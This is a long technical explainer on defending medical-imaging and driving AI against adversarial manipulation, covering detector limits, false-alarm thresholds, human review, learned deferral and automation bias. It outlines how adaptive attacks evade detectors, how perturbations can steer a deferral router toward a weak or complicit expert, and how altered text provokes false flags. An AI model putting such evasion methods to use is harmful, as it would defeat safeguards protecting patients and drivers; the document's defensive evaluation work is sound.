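### Why detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a system that reliably detects perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer despite perturbations of half that size, ε/2. In this sense, noticing that an image is suspicious is not much easier than working out what it originally showed.

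The proof starts with a system that labels a genuine image x correctly. If someone changes x by up to ε, the system either still labels it correctly or rejects it. Now suppose that an attacker changes x by up to ε/2, producing x̂. The new classifier works like this:

1. If the system accepts x̂, use its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

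The search always succeeds, because the genuine image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find another image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the classifier gives the right answer.

A detector that works at 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier that works at 4/255. Researchers know a lot about how well hardened classifiers perform, so they can use the proof to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way and found that the results for 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One distance-based detector implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, while the best hardened classifier managed 59%. The main reason was that most developers had tested only fixed attacks, whereas the proof concerns the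 worst possible attack.

The proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, because the search in step 2 would take far too long to run. Nor does it rule out that a classifier with unlimited computing time might be that good. Tramèr doubts this because hardened classifiers seem to be held back by a shortage of training data, not of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. This is a reasonable argument from experience, but not part of the proof. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property, so the result doesn't carry over to stickers on road signs.

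The same check works for the radiology test. Tramèr estimates the share of images that a system handles correctly under attack by subtracting three error rates from 100%: false alarms, missed attacks and the model's ordinary mistakes. For one chest X-ray model tested against the three attacks with a fixed size limit, these rates were about 3%, 1% and 6% respectively, which leaves 90%. If the test worked equally well against every attack up to 2.5/255, that would imply that a classifier exists that correctly classifies about 90% of chest X-rays under attacks up to 1.3/255. Before accepting that the test resists adaptive attacks, a buyer could ask whether any hardened chest X-ray model reaches that accuracy.

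### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more manipulated inputs but also flags more genuine ones. The table shows the effect on two detectors, both tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The figures for the noise test are for one of the several noise levels at which Hosseini and colleagues reproduced it.

| Detector and attack | Caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
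|---|---|---|
| 2019 noise test, fixed attack | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 2019 noise test, adaptive attack | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 2026 verifier, adaptive attack | 21.5% | 38.8% |

Lowering the noise test's threshold helps little against the fixed attack, because the test already catches nearly everything, and doesn't make the test effective against the adaptive attack. For the verifier, lowering the threshold involves a real tradeoff. In the invented hospital with 20 manipulated scans in 10,000, and assuming the same rates applied to scans, moving from a 1% to a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about eight manipulated scans instead of four, but false alarms would rise from about 100 to 499.

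Lowering the threshold would therefore produce about 115 more false alarms for each additional manipulated scan caught. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing a manipulated scan does more than 115 times as much harm as a false alarm, counting the reviewer's time as part of the false alarm's harm. If manipulation were ten times as common, the figure would be about 11. A hospital can't choose a threshold sensibly without at least a rough estimate of the base rate and these harms.

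The hospital sets the threshold from the detector's scores on scans it has good reason to think are genuine. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the 95th percentile, the score that 95% of genuine images fall below, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The radiology test similarly uses a rule of two standard deviations. If the differences were normally distributed, this would flag 4.6% of genuine images, and three standard deviations would flag 0.3%. In practice, the rate varied from 0.9% to 5.9% between combinations of model, images and attack, so a hospital should measure its own false-alarm rate instead of relying on the rule.

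Estimating a detector's false-alarm rate takes a fair number of genuine scans. If it flags 10 of 1,000, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis takes even more scans. The verifier does this for any answer with at least 20 genuine examples, but with only 20, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores, so a shared threshold may be safer for a rare disease.

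Testing on genuine scans measures the detector's false-alarm rate, but not how many manipulations it catches. The threshold may also stop working when the images change. Demchenko and colleagues report that scores from the detectors they studied varied between image collections, and that these detectors come with no ready-made threshold. A new scanner or software update is therefore a good reason to remeasure the false-alarm rate.

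### Questions for a supplier

A supplier may quote a single accuracy figure for a detector. These questions help a buyer find out what it means:

- What does "accuracy" refer to? The radiology paper's summary gives an accuracy of up to 99.8%, but this is the share of perturbed images caught in the best single combination of model, images and attack. In the invented hospital, a detector that never raised a flag would also be 99.8% accurate, because only 0.2% of the scans are manipulated.

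- What share of manipulated inputs does it catch at the false-alarm rate we would use? An AUC doesn't answer this. The verifier's AUC of 79% sounds respectable, but it caught only 21.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

- Did anyone attack the detector itself, and how hard did they try? The developers of the 2019 noise test had suggested an adaptive attack, and their test still caught 48.8% of those perturbations at the settings in the table above. The stronger attack by Hosseini and colleagues cut this to 2.2%. If the detector uses random noise, the attack has to take the randomness into account. An independent team has less reason to stop early.

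- Which kinds of manipulation did the test include, and how large were they? A result for perturbations says little about patches, planted text or a tumour added to a scan.

- Which inputs did the test leave out? The supplier should give results that include images the model misread and those on which it was unsure.

- How many of the attempted attacks both fooled the model and escaped the detector? *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, which covers networks of connected sensors, recommends reporting this figure alongside the share of attacks that evade the detector. It shows how much risk remains when the two work together.

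- How many manipulated inputs did the test use? If the detector caught 95 out of 100, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

- Whose genuine images set the threshold, and who will reset it? A false-alarm rate from a public collection of children's X-rays may not hold in an adult clinic.

- How much time does it add? The radiology test runs the model nine times per image, which is probably acceptable for a scan but could be too slow for a car's camera.

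A detector tested only against fixed attacks may still be useful. The sensor review argues that failing against an adaptive attack limits the protection one can claim for a detector but doesn't make the detector worthless. A hospital could reasonably use such a detector to catch ready-made attacks, provided it doesn't treat an unflagged scan as proven genuine.

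## Deciding which cases a person reviews

A hospital that has chosen a detector must still decide which scans a person checks for manipulation. The person can check every scan, only those the detector flags, or only those on which a radiologist and the diagnostic model disagree. In a fourth option, called learned deferral, software trained on past cases assigns each new case to the model or a person.

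### A year of scans

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year and someone manipulates 10 of them. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them together in one hospital. The first detector has a sensitivity of 39% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, like the verifier in the previous section when its developers attacked it. The second has a sensitivity of 94.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, the averages in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* for attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Reviewers catch 75% of manipulated scans and wrongly suspect 25% of genuine ones, in line with the 75% accuracy of the radiologists who sorted ChatGPT's X-rays from real ones.

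Let M be the number of manipulated scans and G the number of genuine ones. The detector has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, and the reviewers have r and q. If detector and reviewers make their errors independently, the formulas are:

- Reviewing only flags: catches M × s × r and casts doubt on G × f × q genuine scans
- Acting on either a flag or a reviewer's doubt: catches M × [1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)] and casts doubt on G × [1 − (1 − f)(1 − q)] genuine scans

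The first detector flags about 4 manipulated scans and 5,000 genuine ones, so about one in 1,300 flagged scans is manipulated. For the second detector, about one in 320 is.

| Arrangement | Scans a person checks | Manipulated scans caught | Genuine scans doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, no detector | 100,000 | 7.5 | 25,000 |
| First detector, review flags only | 5,000 | 2.9 | 1,250 |
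| First detector, act on a flag or a reviewer's doubt | 100,000 | 8.5 | 28,750 |
| Second detector, review flags only | 3,000 | 7.1 | 750 |
| Second detector, act on a flag or a reviewer's doubt | 100,000 | 9.9 | 27,250 |
| Second detector, act on every flag without review | 0 | 9.5 | 3,000 |

Neither arrangement is attractive with the first detector. Reviewing only the scans it flags misses seven of the ten manipulated scans. Acting on either warning misses only one or two, but the hospital then has to investigate about 79 genuine scans every day. Each additional manipulated scan caught comes with about 5,000 more genuine scans wrongly doubted.

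The second detector does better than the reviewers even when nobody checks its flags. But this holds only while attackers don't try to evade the detector. Its performance can be expected to drop a lot when they do, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### When the detector and the reviewer miss the same scans

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the software and the reviewers make errors independently, since a skilful forgery may be hard for both to spot. Let m be the share of manipulated scans that both miss. Acting on either warning then catches M × (1 − m), and reviewing only flagged scans catches M × (s + r − 1 + m). With the first detector, m can be anything from 0 to 25%, because the reviewers miss only 25% of manipulated scans.

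| How often both miss the same scan | m | Caught by reviewing flags only | Caught by acting on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 1.4 | 10 |
| As often as chance predicts | 15% | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| More often than chance | 20% | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| As often as possible | 25% | 3.9 | 7.5 |

In the last row, the detector finds nothing that the reviewers would have missed, so a hospital that reviews everything would catch no more manipulated cases by adding it. Reviewing only flagged cases works slightly better here, because the reviewers confirm every correct flag.

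Reviewers and detectors can also raise false alarms on the same scans. If reviewers doubted every genuine scan that the first detector flagged, perhaps because those patients had moved during the scan, they would doubt 5,000 genuine scans instead of 1,250 when reviewing only flagged scans.

Reviewers are more likely to disagree with the detector about perturbations, because the second detector finds changes too small for people to see. A reviewer who looks at a correctly flagged scan will probably see nothing wrong and dismiss the flag. If reviewers doubt perturbed scans no more often than genuine ones, r falls to 25%, and reviewing the second detector's flags catches 2.4 manipulated scans instead of 7.1. A hospital therefore shouldn't let a reviewer overrule a flag just because the scan looks normal. It would learn more by having the reviewer diagnose the scan and comparing that diagnosis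 with the model's.

### Reviewing disagreements

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe an evasion attack as one that changes a model's decision so that it disagrees with the consensus of human decisions. Such a disagreement is therefore a sign of an attack, whatever method the attacker used. To check for disagreements, a hospital needs a radiologist to read each scan before seeing the model's answer, and a second reader to settle the cases where the two differ.

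Suppose that all 10 manipulations hide a cancer from the model but leave it visible to people. If radiologists find 70% of these cancers, a figure from the mammogram study described below, seven of the ten manipulated scans go to a second reader. If radiologists and the model also disagree on 10% of genuine scans, the second reader gets another 10,000 or so. That is twice as many scans as the first detector flags, but reviewing them is more useful than checking false flags, which reveal nothing about the patient. When the radiologist and the model disagree over whether there is a cancer, one of them is wrong, so the second reader may correct an ordinary mistake.

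The hospital could keep its most expensive checks, such as repeat scans, for cases with both a flag and a disagreement. With the second detector, and again assuming independence, this would select 6.6 of the 10 manipulated scans and about 300 genuine ones, so about one in 46 of the selected scans would be manipulated. In practice, it would probably select more than 300 genuine scans, since a poor-quality scan can cause both a false flag and a disagreement.

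Content tampering defeats a rule that sends scans to a second reader only when the radiologist and the screening model disagree. In the 2019 CT experiment, the radiologists nearly always made the same mistake as the model, so fewer than one in ten altered scans would have reached a second reader.

### Why people miss rare targets

The reviewers' 75% comes from an experiment in which half the images were synthetic. A reviewer who sees one manipulated scan in every 10,000 will probably catch a smaller share, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

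Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this effect with practising radiologists in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, which raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours.

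The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. They wrongly reported a problem in 20% of the healthy mammograms during normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less motivated, so it would not explain why they missed fewer cancers. Some of the mammograms also came from women whose cancer an earlier reader had overlooked, so 30% may be too high for cancers in general.

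Laboratory volunteers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when one appeared in half of the displays, 16% when one appeared in a tenth, and 30% when one appeared in a hundredth. There seem to be two reasons. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and eye tracking shows that they more often fail to look at the target at all. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target.

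The second reason could change the worked example even if the reviewers were just as skilled. Reviewers who catch 75% of manipulated scans and doubt 25% of genuine ones have a d′ of about 1.35. If they kept the same d′ but became strict enough to doubt only 5% of genuine scans, they would catch 38% of the manipulated ones. Reviewing every scan would then catch 3.8 of the 10 manipulated ones and cast doubt on 5,000 genuine ones, almost exactly what the first detector achieves alone. A hospital might even prefer these reviewers because it would have 20,000 fewer false doubts to investigate.

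If a person reviews only the scans that a detector flags, manipulated scans make up a larger share of what they check, but with the second detector that share is still only one in 320. To raise it to even the 1% in the mammogram study, that detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.94% with no loss of sensitivity.

Attempts to correct the effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises earlier experiments that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right was the only remedy that helped, but it also raised false alarms. However, Kunar cites later work in which a second reader did reduce misses, so the evidence on pairs is mixed.

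Feedback seems to help reviewers adjust to how common abnormal cases are. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells made this adjustment only when they received feedback. The feedback didn't make them better at telling the cells apart. A hospital with 10 manipulated scans a year, most of which it may never discover, gives its reviewers almost no feedback unless it supplies practice cases.

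### Why people stop heeding flags

Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold low to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting problem, often called the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust the system less, respond more slowly and ignore more of its warnings after many false alarms. If reviewers properly check only a share c of the flags, the number of manipulated scans caught falls to M × s × r × c. With the first detector, reviewers who neglected half the flags would catch about 1.5 of the 10 instead of 2.9.

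Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, while the rest responded to all or none. Reviewers who matched their response rate to the first detector's reliability would check about four of its 5,000 flags a year and almost certainly miss every manipulated scan. But the least reliable alarms in the experiment were true a quarter of the time, so it can't show how people respond when only one alarm in 1,300 is true.

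In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport security screeners a simulated X-ray task with automated explosives detection. How far these professionals followed the alarms also depended on the share that were real. The researchers recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when that share is below half. At least half of the second detector's flags would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one genuine scan in 10,500, so any hospital with manipulation this rare needs such instructions. To spare the reviewer from deciding each time whether a flag deserves attention, the instructions could require the same steps for every flag, such as checking the scan's signature and getting a diagnosis from someone who hasn't seen the model's answer.

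The evidence from driving is less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. The paper cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers respond less, and others in which drivers responded about equally often at different false-alarm rates. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

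Radiologists already work with alerts from AI tools that look for bleeding in the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that 50% to 61% of these alerts are correct even where bleeding is uncommon, and describes the false ones as manageable because they only prompt a radiologist to look sooner. Some users may disagree. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, specialists in brain imaging were more likely than other radiologists to say that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If radiologists can find a tool that is right half the time burdensome, few of them are likely to support a manipulation detector that is right once in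 320 flags.

Attackers can also alter texts to provoke false flags. In Rusert's *RedHerring Attack* (2025), the majority view of three annotators matched the detector's result on 41% of texts altered this way, compared with 87% of unaltered texts.

### Learned deferral

The arrangements described so far apply one rule to every scan. In learned deferral, software called a router estimates whether the model or the expert is likely to do better on each scan and chooses between them. According to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the best rule is to defer to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set threshold. The loss measures how bad an answer is, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

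Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a more general version for several experts, one of which can be the diagnostic model. If x is the scan and y the correct answer, sending the case to expert j costs

c_j(x, y) = ψ(e_j(x), y) + β_j

where e_j(x) is the expert's answer, ψ the loss from that answer and β_j the fee for consulting the expert. The router doesn't know y, so it estimates each expert's average cost for scans like x and picks the lowest.

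Suppose the model has an 8% chance of misreading a particular X-ray and a radiologist has a 3% chance. If the radiologist's time counts as 0.04 of an error, the expected loss is 0.08 for the model and 0.07 (0.03 + 0.04) for the radiologist, so the case goes to the radiologist. If the model's chance of error were 6%, the model would read the X-ray instead.

The 2026 method also chooses what information the expert receives. Extra information is worth getting if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for getting it. If an earlier scan would cut the radiologist's chance of error from 3% to 1% and the penalty for fetching it is 0.005, the system should fetch it. This could suit suspected tampering, where an earlier scan or a copy from another hospital may be more useful than a second opinion on the same image.

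Reviewing a flag from the first detector has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of catching a manipulation, so it is justified only if a catch is worth more than about 1,700 times the average cost of a review, including follow-up when the reviewer wrongly suspects manipulation. For the second detector, a catch must be worth more than about 420 times that cost.

It is hard to train the router to recognise manipulated scans. The router learns from past cases with known correct answers, and nearly all of those are genuine. It may therefore learn to send a radiologist the blurred X-rays that the model often gets wrong, but a manipulated scan can look like a clear, easy case that the model normally gets right. Ten manipulated scans a year, most of them undetected, are far too few to correct this, so the hospital would have to add artificial examples. The router might still not recognise kinds of attack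 that those examples leave out.

### Attacks on the router

A router also bases its choice on the input, so an attacker can manipulate that choice. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies two such attacks. One sends cases to any expert who is worse than the best choice. The other sends them to a particular expert, such as the weakest one or an accomplice who is paid for each case.

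Their defence, SARD, trains the router on the worst perturbations up to a set size. It penalises the router if a perturbation changes the differences between its scores for the experts. The table shows results before and after an attack.

| Task and measure | Ordinary router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what a photograph shows, accuracy | 72.8%, then 17.2% | 67.0%, then 49.8% |
| The same, with cases sent to the weakest expert | 72.8%, then 13.4% | 67.0%, then 64.8% |
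| Finding objects in photographs, average precision | 44.4, then 9.7 | 43.9, then 39.0 |
| Predicting house prices, error (lower is better) | 0.17, then 0.29 | 0.17, then 0.17 |

SARD is clearly better under attack, but on the first task it is 5.8 percentage points less accurate when there is no attack. If all errors are equally harmful, it is the better choice only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. In the example hospital, 0.01% are. The case for SARD is stronger on the other two tasks, where it lost little or no accuracy without an attack.

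The paper's guarantee of optimal allocation under attack means that SARD has a proven property called consistency. Training can't directly minimise the number of wrong choices under attack, so SARD minimises a smoother substitute. Consistency means that, under certain assumptions, getting close to the best possible value of the substitute also brings the router close to the best possible allocation. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so the guarantee holds even if the best possible router does badly against perturbations of a given size.

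The experiments also leave out much of what happens in a hospital. The attack affected only the router, and the experts answered as if they had received the original input. In practice, a diagnostic model would also receive the perturbed scan and might misread it. The experts in the photograph-naming task were simulations that were right 94% of the time on their assigned categories, and those in the other tasks were trained models. No people took part, so the experiments did not test how a tired radiologist would handle hundreds of extra cases sent by an attack.

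### A graded response in vehicles

A car can't wait for another person to review a suspicious scene, but it could adjust its driving in proportion to the risk. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RAIL.

RAIL monitors three warning signs and rates each from 0 to 1. The first is a mismatch between the path the car planned and the path it is following. The second is how soon it would hit something. The third is how unusual the readings are from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It combines the ratings rᵢ, using weights wᵢ of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, into an intrusion risk score:

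score = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

For ratings of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.42. At or below the threshold of 0.3, the car drives normally. Above it, the software selects a protective adjustment, such as a speed cap, extra braking or a limit on steering, and blends it with the planned action:

action = (1 − α) × planned action + α × protective action

The weight given to the protective action, α, rises with the risk. For example, if the car was about to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the protective action is to brake at 3, an α of 0.5 makes the car brake gently at 1. A false alarm therefore usually causes a small slowdown instead of an emergency stop. A person can also override the system at any time.

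The researchers say that one strong warning sign is enough to raise the score, but with these weights, only an imminent collision can trigger a response by itself. If the lidar readings are as abnormal as possible and the other two ratings are zero, the score is exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold.

In tests, the researchers injected false steering and acceleration commands or made the lidar register an obstacle that wasn't there. With false commands, RAIL completed 68% of the drives, a person took over in 37%, and 34% ended with the car crashing or leaving the road. The next most successful method completed 62%, a person took over in 74%, and 65% ended with the car crashing or leaving the road. With the false obstacle, RAIL completed 80% of the drives, and a person took over in only 3%.

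Neither attack involved an altered sign or road marking. A car that fails to recognise a stop sign can follow its planned path perfectly, with normal lidar readings and nothing in front of it, so RAIL would detect nothing wrong until another vehicle crossed the car's path. RAIL might detect a road patch if the planned path came from a map, but probably not if the path came from the same camera that the patch had affected.

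All the tests ran in driving simulators, and the tests with attacks used only one simulator. The results include human takeovers and a human expert's driving scores, but the researchers report no study of how ordinary drivers respond when the car adjusts its own steering or braking. A driver who feels the car slow down for no visible reason might press the accelerator, which would count as an override. The researchers leave further study of whether people understand the system, and how much work it creates for them, for later.

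## Keeping reviewers from following a wrong machine output

In the previous section's example, radiologists who read each scan before seeing the model's answer contradicted the model on seven of ten hidden cancers. Radiologists who see the answer first would probably contradict it less often because of automation bias. If the results of a recent eye-tracking experiment applied here, they would contradict it on about four of the ten.

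### How a wrong output changes a reading

A wrong output can cause an error of commission, in which the reviewer acts on bad advice, for example by ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue that the software marked. It can also cause an error of omission, in which the reviewer misses something because the software didn't mark it. An attacker who hides a cancer from the model needs the reviewer to make an error of omission.

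Reviewers follow wrong machine outputs partly because people search less when software has already searched, much as drivers watch the road less when the car steers itself. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. The marks cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. Many of the radiologists assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Such software is meant to save time this way, and searching less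 does no harm as long as the marks are right.

Anchoring also plays a part, because people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little as they look at the evidence. The output may also raise a reviewer's confidence without a second look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Those who changed their rating gave more varied reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

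Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured errors of omission directly. They tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then assessed the same 60 six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the system missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers was 71% without the system and 39% with it.

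On the cancers they missed, the readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6%. That is too small to explain the misses unless the readers skipped exactly the places where the cancers were. More likely, many of them looked at the right spot and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it.

The size of the effect is uncertain because every reader used the AI in the second round. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it, the opposite of what following the AI would produce. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case in which six of the ten readers marked a healthy breast unaided, but only two did so when the AI showed marks with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. The readers may have found such low scores reassuring.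 Or they may have been more willing to clear everyone in the second round, which would have lowered their sensitivity too. Starting half the readers with the AI would have separated these explanations.

### Planted errors and the reader's experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports what has become the standard experiment on wrong AI ratings. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of suspicion that guides whether a patient needs a biopsy. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The researchers had chosen these suggestions and made the first ten correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

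AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan planted subtler errors. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI ratings, then with AI ratings and heatmaps showing which regions the model had relied on. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, so that they were wrong but still plausible.

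In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainees written breast-imaging reports with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Some estimates were wrong, and these were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The table also includes the ten scans on which the aneurysm software marked something harmless.

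| Study and measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings when the AI was right, then wrong | 79.7%, 19.8% | 81.3%, 24.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Pesapane and colleagues: wrong ratings followed when the AI came first | 41.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Kim and colleagues: false marks rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI, then with it | 63.3%, 23.3% | 60.0%, 46.7% | 63.3%, 63.3% |
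| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct plan for the patient when the AI was right, then wrong | 77.3%, 45.3% | No such group | 90.7%, 89.3% |

Experience helped in all four studies, but it gave full protection only in the last two. The advanced trainees had an easier job than the others because they were checking a number against a report that already described the findings. The wrong numbers were also far off, which made them much easier to notice than a rating that is off by one category. The trainees' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 to 1 when it was wrong, so they evidently noticed.

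Experience may also protect less against errors that hide disease. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that in the 2023 experiment, radiologists at every level were equally likely to follow the AI when it suggested too low a rating. The experienced readers did better because they resisted ratings that were too high. In the aneurysm study, the very experienced radiologists resisted every false mark, but the errors they faced were all false marks on healthy arteries, so their results do not show whether they would catch aneurysms that the software had missed.

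The 2023 figures somewhat overstate the harm if read as a before-and-after comparison, because the radiologists rated no mammograms unaided. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were different images from the 28 with correct ones, so some of the gap could reflect harder images. The aneurysm study avoids this problem because the same radiologists read the same scans with and without the marks. The least experienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without the marks and all of them with the marks, a benefit that a hospital would lose by removing them.

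Two of the aneurysm readers said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Among the least experienced readers, recommendations for a further MRI scan on the false marks rose from 9 to 21. An attacker who wants to waste a hospital's time could therefore succeed even if reviewers don't believe the output.

### Physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half of the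 physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free advice had the right first-choice diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

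The average covers all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If they account for the whole loss, they lost about 40 points per flawed case.

The trial may show the effect of wrong information rather than of automation. A physician who reads a false statement in a textbook or hears one from a colleague will also do worse. The trial had no group that could rule this out, because everyone knew the advice came from ChatGPT.

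A third group that received the same flawed recommendations, presented as a colleague's opinion, would help separate the effect of automation from the effect of wrong information. Any amount by which it outscored the ChatGPT group would be the effect of automation, while equally low scores would mean that wrong information from any source was the cause. A fourth group with no advice would also be useful, since part of the 14 points may be help that the flawed-advice group didn't get, rather than harm from the flawed advice.

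A 2021 experiment by Gaube, Suresh and others came close to this design. According to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels. That supports the objection, at least for advice from experts.

For a hospital worried about manipulated inputs, the objection affects the choice of remedy more than the seriousness of the danger. The patient is equally badly off whichever label misled the doctor. But if any confident wrong answer has this effect, reminding staff that AI makes mistakes will help little, and it makes more sense to have them form their own judgement before they see anyone else's.

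### Did clinicians resist wrong advice about skin disease?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, seems to point the other way. The researchers tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, and report that experienced physicians resisted the AI's mistakes while lay people followed them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* dates the journal version to August 2026.

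The lay participants decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. It presented its answer in one of four ways, and the table shows how each changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
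| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The AI gave ten right answers out of 12, so the written explanation still raised accuracy by an average of (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. By the same arithmetic, it would do more harm than good only if the AI were wrong more than 39% of the time. A hospital or app developer who looks only at average accuracy would therefore choose the written explanation, but for a patient whose photograph an attacker has manipulated, the AI is always wrong and the explanation lowers accuracy by 21.1 points.

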